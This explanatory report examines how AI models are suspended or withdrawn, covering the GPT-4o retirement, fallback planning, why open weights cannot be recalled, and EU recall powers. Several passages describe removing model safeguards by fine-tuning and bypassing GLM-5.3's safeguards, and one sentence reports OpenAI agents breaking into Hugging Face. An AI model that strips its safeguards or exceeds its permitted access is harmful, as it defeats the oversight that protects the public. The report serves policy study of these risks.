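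That argument is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, which blocked much security work anyway. Programmers could also still use Opus 4.8. Attackers had alternatives too. In *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, says he used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware in a demonstration. A suspension may still be worth the disruption to users if attackers need the suspended model for their worst attacks.

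### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Some users also suffer a more personal loss when a developer withdraws a model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This was a product replacement, not an emergency measure, but users' reaction shows what a developer may face if it suspends a popular model for safety.

Users protested at once. "4o wasn't just a tool for me," wrote one in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The user said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, while Platformer says that on the Sunday, three days after the launch, Sam Altman promised to bring the model back. Paying users had it again by 13 August, according to SiliconANGLE's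 *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers liked its warmth and needed more time to change how they worked, especially on creative tasks. It had since added more personality to later models and let users choose a friendlier style. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

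That percentage makes the remaining group look smaller than it was. If it applied to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported a few months earlier, it would be 800,000 people. If only subscribers could select GPT-4o, as in August, then a higher percentage of those who could choose it did so. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another user revolt before the removal, partly because users found the newer model cold, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

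The warmth people missed in GPT-4o was hard to separate from the sycophancy that had made it risky for some of them. Users who are most attached to a flattering model may be the most vulnerable to its flattery and the most distressed when it is withdrawn. Their protests are good evidence that losing the model hurts them, but not that the model was safe.

A developer can make a planned retirement easier on users by giving them notice, a replacement they have already tried, and time to finish projects. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organisations keep some older models for a limited transition period. A serious fault would leave no time for this, but the developer could still tell users immediately what had happened, preserve their conversations, and direct people in distress to human help.

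### Planning for a model to disappear

Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies to include the loss of an AI model in their continuity plans, as they would a power cut. In *Thought for the week*, he suggests they consider using several models, although he concedes that this is "potentially costly and inefficient".

Forrester advises companies to list every process that requests a specific model, including those inside software they have bought. It also recommends putting a layer of software between their programs and the models, so that they can redirect requests in one place. Finally, it advises them to test a fallback before they need one, because models behave differently even with the same prompt.

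A company that uses a model to sort insurance claims might test its fallback by running 1,000 old claims through both models and having people check the cases where the results differ. If the fallback makes 20 more mistakes than the main model, the company can decide in advance to send the largest claims to human staff during an outage. It should also switch some live work to the fallback every few months, because either model may have changed since the last test.

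The choice of fallback depends on what might fail. An older model from the same developer is easy to set up and will probably behave similarly, but one fault can affect both models. *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Anthropic investigated errors across several other Claude models on 23 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still suspended. A model from another company protects against faults shared by one developer's models.

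A backup model from another company may not protect customers against government restrictions. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. A customer that had planned to replace Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 might have been unable to get either, since OpenAI had limited that release at the US government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

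If a customer uses two providers that are each unavailable on 1 day in 100, for unrelated reasons, the customer will lose both on about 1 day in 10,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance each day of an order suspending both would raise that to about 11 days in 10,000. Adding a third provider covered by the same order would barely help.

A weaker model is more likely to stay available after an order aimed at the most capable ones, as Opus 4.8 did in June. Forrester also suggests running models locally and considering foreign providers as backups, but it warns against simply switching to a foreign one, because that replaces dependence on one government with dependence on another. For essential work, such as sending out ambulances, the last fallback should probably be trained people with a procedure that needs no AI model.

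### Whether dependence could make suspension impossible

O'Brien and colleagues suspected in 2023 that companies would hesitate to pull a model built into thousands of products. A stronger worry is that people and businesses will eventually depend on AI so heavily that no company or government will dare to suspend an important model, however dangerous.

OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 supports the worry, since the company restored a model it had withdrawn within days, even though users had a newer one. Governments face similar pressure from large institutions. The Commerce Department let more than 100 of these institutions use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the remaining controls.

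But the June order shows that a model's commercial importance does not rule out a suspension. Herrera and Nolan report that investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion and that the company was preparing to list its shares. The government issued the order anyway, and Anthropic complied. OpenAI also eventually retired GPT-4o, after most users had switched away from it.

Neither case is a severe test, because Fable 5 was three days old and GPT-4o had few users left. None of the cases in the table involved a government shutting down a model that hospitals, banks and utilities had depended on for years. There is therefore no proof that suspension will become impossible, or that governments would act in time.

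Rehearsed fallbacks are the best reply, because they reduce the cost that would make officials hesitate. In the earlier example, a fault might do an extra $450,000 of harm a day, and a suspension that cost users $200,000 a day was justified if the fault was at least 44% likely to be real. If growing dependence raised the cost to $400,000, the fault would have to be at least 89% likely. Above $450,000, suspension would not be justified even if the fault were certain. If practice with the fallback brought the cost down to $100,000, the required probability would fall to 22%.

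Individual companies will probably rehearse too little, because each pays for its own backup while everyone benefits if a government can safely switch off a dangerous model. Regulators could therefore require hospitals, power companies and other essential services to hold regular exercises in which they run for a day without their main model. Developers could take part by moving a small share of ordinary traffic to the fallback each month, which would also show whether they had enough computers.

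Rehearsals would not help if every available model had the same dangerous fault, or if the fallback could no longer do work that society had come to need. They would also make it easier for officials to suspend a model for bad reasons, because fewer people would suffer and complain. A country that prepares well for suspensions therefore needs rules on evidence and hearings even more.

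## Whether an open-weight release can be undone

A rehearsed fallback helps only if somebody can switch off the main model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can switch off every copy. The developer, the websites that distribute the files and the companies that run the model can still make it harder to get. These measures work much better against careless use than against deliberate misuse.

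### Why nobody can recall published weights

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" of an open-weight model. Downloaded weights run on other people's computers without contacting the developer, who therefore has no list of users and no way to send them a correction. A company that hosts a model can repair it for everyone at once, but an open-weight developer can only publish a repaired version and hope that people switch.

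Deleting the original files achieves little once people have copied them, because anyone who still has a copy can upload the model again. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model, and each is 99% likely to delete it when asked. The chance that all of them delete it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

Users can also change the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests generally leaves the underlying ability in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier research that describes fine-tuning, a short round of further training, as adding a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. A little more training can bring those abilities back. One skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, as Stokel-Walker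 (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

### What remained available after real withdrawals

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft had released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives permanent and irrevocable permission to copy, so it probably had no legal way to stop them.

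Other withdrawals ended similarly.

| Model | What happened | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face disabled downloads of a model that its maker had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum | Copies on other sites |
| WizardLM 2, 2024 | Microsoft deleted it within hours | Copies on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway, which had published this image generator, deleted its Hugging Face files without explanation | A community copy on Hugging Face and a great many modified versions |
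| VibeVoice, 2025 | Microsoft withdrew the code and the larger version of this speech generator, citing uses it had not intended | Community copies on Hugging Face |
| Modified GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hugging Face removed a version advertised for offensive hacking | Another version by the same person and similar models by others |

Some people copy models in case they disappear. The Hugging Face account *backups* holds a component of VibeVoice and a version of DeepSeek's R1, and someone who maintains the account also maintains a copy of the larger VibeVoice model. An undated post, *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, says converted copies of an image generator stayed online after the official ones were gone, but it doesn't say why Microsoft removed them.

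Removal by the hub can limit access more than removal by the developer. When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, programs that requested the model from Runway's address stopped working, but their owners only had to switch to the address of a community copy on the same site, Hugging Face. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, people had to look for it on other sites. That would deter someone who was merely curious, but not someone who particularly wanted a model that writes hateful posts.

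The hub also has to apply its rules consistently. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. Stokel-Walker asked why the company had removed one GLM-5.3 variant but left others that their makers advertised in much the same way, and it did not answer. The line is hard to draw because a model without safeguards is not necessarily made for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing safeguards, said that removing them "turns a model into an answering machine". That defence is weak for a model whose description advertises ransomware.

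### What DeepSeek's and Gemma's weights still allowed

When Italy and South Korea acted against DeepSeek's app in early 2025, their actions did not affect the weights of R1, which DeepSeek had published under the permissive MIT licence. An Italian company could still download R1 and run it on its own computers. Microsoft and the search company Perplexity also offered R1 on their own servers, and Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship.

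The Korean regulator's main complaint was that the app sent prompts to another company. Running the weights locally solved that problem because the prompts never left the user's computer, but every copy of R1 still tended to invent facts.

Gemma had the second kind of fault. After Google removed the model from AI Studio, people with downloaded copies could still run it, and it could still produce false allegations. They could also retrain it or connect it to a search engine to reduce its errors, which users of a suspended hosted model cannot do. But anyone who wanted false allegations could keep the original.

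### Which measures remain, and how much use they reach

A developer can stop its own hosted version, ask other hosts to do the same, and press large organisations that run their own copies to replace them. It can ask hubs to remove the files. It can also publish a safer successor or invoke the licence.

Nobody has a full count of how people use any open-weight model, so any figure for the reach of these measures is an estimate. Suppose that 20% of a model's requests go through the developer's own service, 40% through cloud companies and other hosts, 30% through organisations' own servers, and 10% through personal computers. Suppose also that the hosts handling three-quarters of that 40% agree to stop running the model, as do the organisations handling half of that 30%.

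| Measure | Share of current use it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the developer's own service | 20% | Users can move to another host |
| Stopping the cooperative outside hosts | 30% | Small or foreign hosts may carry on |
| Pressing large organisations | 15% | The developer may not know who they are |
| Removing files from hubs | Close to none at first | It affects only new downloads |
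| Publishing a safer successor | Depends on how many people switch | People who want the fault will keep the old version |
| Invoking the licence | Overlaps with the organisations above | Anonymous users can ignore it |

The first three measures together cover 65% of use if nobody moves to another host. If the model accidentally gives bad medical advice, they might prevent roughly 65% of the harm. If the danger is hacking, they might prevent almost none, because criminals will be in the other 35% or will soon move there. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe, a security researcher, expected a black market to develop for secretly hosting powerful open models for attackers, much like the existing one for stolen passwords.

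These shares depend heavily on a model's size. Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary gaming computer, so hosts have little control over it. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion weights. At one byte each, they need 320 gigabytes of memory, about ten times what a top gaming graphics card has, so most people must rent computers or use a hosted service. The *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) describes a method of compressing a smaller model to 1.125 bits per weight while keeping about 90% of its ability. If that worked on GLM-5.3, the weights would fit into 45 gigabytes, which an expensive desktop computer could hold.

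Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and Chinese models account for 41% of its downloads, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*. Removing all the Chinese models would cut off a large share of new downloads from the site, but it would not affect existing copies, and people could still use other hubs, such as China's ModelScope.

A hub would also have to find the converted versions that run on smaller machines. The *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* found that in mid-2026 an official converted version of a model called Ornith had 1.79 million downloads, not counting those of the main files. If a similar model's main files had a million downloads, deleting only those files would stop about 36% of the total. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one automated system may download it hundreds of times and one downloaded copy may serve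 thousands of users.

Licences give a developer less control than their wording suggests. Stable Diffusion 1.5's licence told users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version and reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but Runway had no remote connection to users' copies. Z.ai kept fewer rights over GLM-5.3, whose licence is close to MIT except for one clause with a $10 billion threshold, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. A licence is most useful against a large, identifiable company that wants to avoid a lawsuit.

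A safer successor is probably the best remedy for an accidental fault, provided it is also better at ordinary work. Many people will then switch even if they don't care about the fault. If the successor refuses more and does nothing better, they have a reason to keep using the old model.

### Research on safeguards that survive retraining

Because developers can do so little after publishing weights, researchers have tried to build protection into the weights. Most early attempts gave a finished model extra training meant to make harmful retraining slow and expensive. Between 2023 and 2024 several groups reported progress, but later work found that a few steps of further training often removed the protection. Researchers also found that the tests could make safeguards look more durable than they were.

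"Unlearning", which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, has a similar problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that it tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that even a very short round of training on unrelated material can undo the best methods. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still called the technical protections for open-weight models immature.

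The most promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the text before training begins. Retraining can quickly restore an ability that was only suppressed, but if the model never learned it, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien et al.) is one of the main studies of this method. Tse and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that models trained on filtered text resisted harmful retraining much better than models corrected afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

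A filtered model can still use a dangerous document if someone gives it one or lets it search for one. Researchers also do not know precisely which texts produce which abilities. This matters especially for hacking, because finding a software flaw to attack it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to fix it. A developer could remove most texts about making pathogens from a coding model's training data without much loss, but it could hardly do the same with texts about how software fails.

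Some newer methods would withhold an ability without removing the knowledge from training. In one, the developer tries to concentrate dangerous abilities in separate parts of the model during training, so that those parts can be left out of the release. Researchers have shown this only in small models. In another, the developer would encrypt some of the weights and let approved hardware decrypt them. The developer could then, in principle, recall the model by no longer issuing keys, but nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model. Users would also have to trust whoever held the keys, which would defeat one of their main reasons for choosing open weights.

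*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, March 2026) lists durable safeguards among the field's unsolved problems. Developers should therefore assume for now that a determined user can access any capability of the published weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models determines how long suspending a hosted model can keep a dangerous ability from the public. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the lag at less than a year. Three organisations have since measured it more closely: the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the US government's CAISI in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the research group Epoch AI in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

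| Test | Open model | Closed models of similar ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
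| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | The best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so open models have been catching up. AISI thought its method slightly underestimated open models, because its staff had not tried hard to get the best out of them. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders. On the longest attacks, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked hacking skill or was poor at sustaining a long plan.

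*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) uses this trend to argue that governments can no longer expect to keep advanced hacking abilities away from malicious people. "Moot" goes too far, because if a suspended model is six months ahead of every open one, defenders can use those months to fix software. Much of that time is wasted, however, if the suspension also cuts off defenders' access to the model.

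### Whether irreversibility calls for a higher bar

Critics of unrestricted release can argue that a model needs more testing before an open release than before a hosted one, because nobody can correct a mistake later. This argument does not require them to show that open models are more dangerous than hosted ones.

Suppose access to a model is worth $10 million a month to the public, and there is a 5% chance the model has an ability that would lead to $1 billion of harm. Two months of testing with selected partners before release would have a 60% chance of finding the problem. With an open release, the expected harm is $50 million, so testing prevents $30 million of it and costs $20 million in delayed benefits. If the developer instead hosts the model and can shut it down early enough to prevent 90% of the harm, the expected harm is $5 million. Testing then prevents only $3 million of harm,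 which does not justify the $20 million cost of the delay.

Defenders of open weights would count only the harm a release adds, which researchers call marginal risk. If people could already do 80% of that harm with existing tools, an open release would add only $10 million of expected harm. Testing would prevent $6 million of it and still cost $20 million. The aftermath of Fable 5's suspension illustrates why marginal risk matters, because in Anthropic's comparison an open Chinese model had found the same flaws as Fable 5.

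Estimates of marginal risk can mislead if each developer compares its model only with the previous one. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over successive releases. Five releases that each raise the risk by 20% would multiply it by about 2.5.

GLM-5.3 has become the main test of these arguments. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 and gave selected security partners access first. The company had planned to withhold the weights for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but published them on 25 August, three days early. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged it could not control what people did to the model after that.

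A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

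Epoch AI's experiment is harder to dismiss as a competitor's complaint. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before the fixed version of the browser reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports the experiment, in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to attack six recent Firefox releases. With $1,000 of computing, it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

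In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, because GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had changed. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He also noted that the Firefox attack still requires someone to set up a malicious page and attract victims to it.

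The October disclosures do not settle the dispute, because defenders who find and fix flaws also produce disclosures, so a sharp rise could mean that security is improving. A better test would be to count the successful attacks that used an open model and could not have happened without one, but attackers rarely publish their methods, and developers have no record of how their models are used on private computers.

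Supporters of open weights also have direct evidence of benefit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen passwords in the evidence from leaving its systems. Giving verified security teams access to less restricted hosted models could have prevented the blocked requests, but the passwords would still have left Hugging Face's systems.

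The June order against Anthropic strengthened a different argument, that open weights protect people from arbitrary shutdowns. A week later, Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, worried that the government might restrict open models next. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after Fable 5 went offline, and no order to an American company could take it away from people who had downloaded it. Even AISI counts it as a benefit that providers cannot change or withdraw an open model already in use. Hugging Face (2026) argues that governments benefit too, because they can run open models on domestic computers and depend less on foreign cloud companies.

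If the developer of an open-weight model stops releasing new versions, users can keep the old one and train it further, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that they may reach a "dead end". Without the original data and training methods, they cannot rebuild the model in a substantially different way.

A higher bar for the most capable models would sacrifice less of this protection than it might seem. A hospital that wants a fallback nobody can switch off needs a dependable model, not necessarily the newest. It could use weights that the developer published after several months of hosted service, when many of the model's faults had come to light. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar tiered system, in which developers open a model further as they show that it is safe. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, also recommend staged release for models with moderate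 risks and no release for those with unacceptable risks.

Staging works best if early users cannot copy the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. It is safer to let partners test a model on the developer's computers. Even then, partners can only report what they find, so the developer must be willing to delay or cancel the release. Z.ai's partners had eleven days, which gave them some time to fix flaws in their software but evidently did not produce strong safeguards.

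The case against any delay is that other developers may not wait. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks it would be very risky for American companies to abandon the market for advanced open models. If they held back and Chinese companies did not, attackers would still have powerful models, and the rest of the world would build on Chinese ones. This argument depends on the first open model at a given level of capability doing most of the damage, so it justifies matching a model that is already public much better than publishing first.

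### Whether the EU could recall open weights

The EU's AI Act exempts many open models from some of its duties, but not those with systemic risk. Providers of those models must test them and report serious incidents, just as they would for closed models with systemic risk, and the Commission could order them to withdraw or recall a model.

The provider could carry out only part of such an order. It could delete its own files, stop its hosted service, and ask hubs and known customers to remove their copies. The Act defines a recall by its aim, so a provider that took all these steps might comply even if thousands of copies kept running. Under any other reading, the Commission could fine a company for failing to do something impossible.

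The Commission could achieve much more if it acted after a model's hosted launch but before its weights were published, because it could then restrict the model to hosted access. But Z.ai left only seven working days between announcing GLM-5.3 and publishing its weights, fewer than the ten that a provider normally has to respond to a proposed order. The Commission would have had to use the exception for urgent cases, and the hosted version would have had to be on the EU market already.

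The Act is harder to apply to modified copies. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change is significant enough, and the Commission's guidelines suggest, as a rule of thumb, a threshold of more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who posts an unrestricted version may have none of a provider's duties, even though that version is more dangerous than the original.

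That leaves the hubs that host the weights and the businesses that use the model. EU law requires hosting services to deal with reports of illegal content, but a file of weights that could help a hacker is not obviously illegal. National authorities could act against products built on the model, such as a medical chatbot, if those products broke the rules for AI systems. This would protect many ordinary users from a faulty model but do very little to stop criminals from using it.

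### What cannot be undone for hosted models

A developer can replace a hosted model in a day, but this doesn't undo the effects of answers the model has already given. A programmer may have copied insecure code into a product, and a patient may have changed the dose of a medicine. If the developer kept its records and noted which version produced each answer, it could search for faulty answers and warn the users who received them, but not the people those users had passed them on to.

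Other models may also pick up a faulty model's output, as Grok 4 did with the "MechaHitler" joke it found on the web. Blocking a search result is fairly easy, but dealing with training data is harder. Suspending a model does not change another company's model that has already been trained on its answers. That company would have to identify the answers, remove them and train again, and it might not know that the original model was faulty. If it collected the answers in breach of the developer's terms, it would have a good reason not to ask the developer about faults, since asking could reveal the breach.

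A hosted model whose weights have been stolen is much like an open-weight one, because the developer can shut down its own service but not the thief's copy. Reputable hubs and hosts would be more willing to remove a stolen model than one its developer chose to publish, but the thief doesn't need them. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues therefore advised developers to be careful about their own security and about which partners hold a model's weights.

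A developer can give staff more time to notice a theft of model weights by limiting outgoing traffic from the computers that store them. Copying 1 terabyte of weights takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. The limit hardly affects customers, because text answers are tiny compared with the weights. It does not help if the thief takes a disk containing the weights, or if nobody checks the traffic during the copying.
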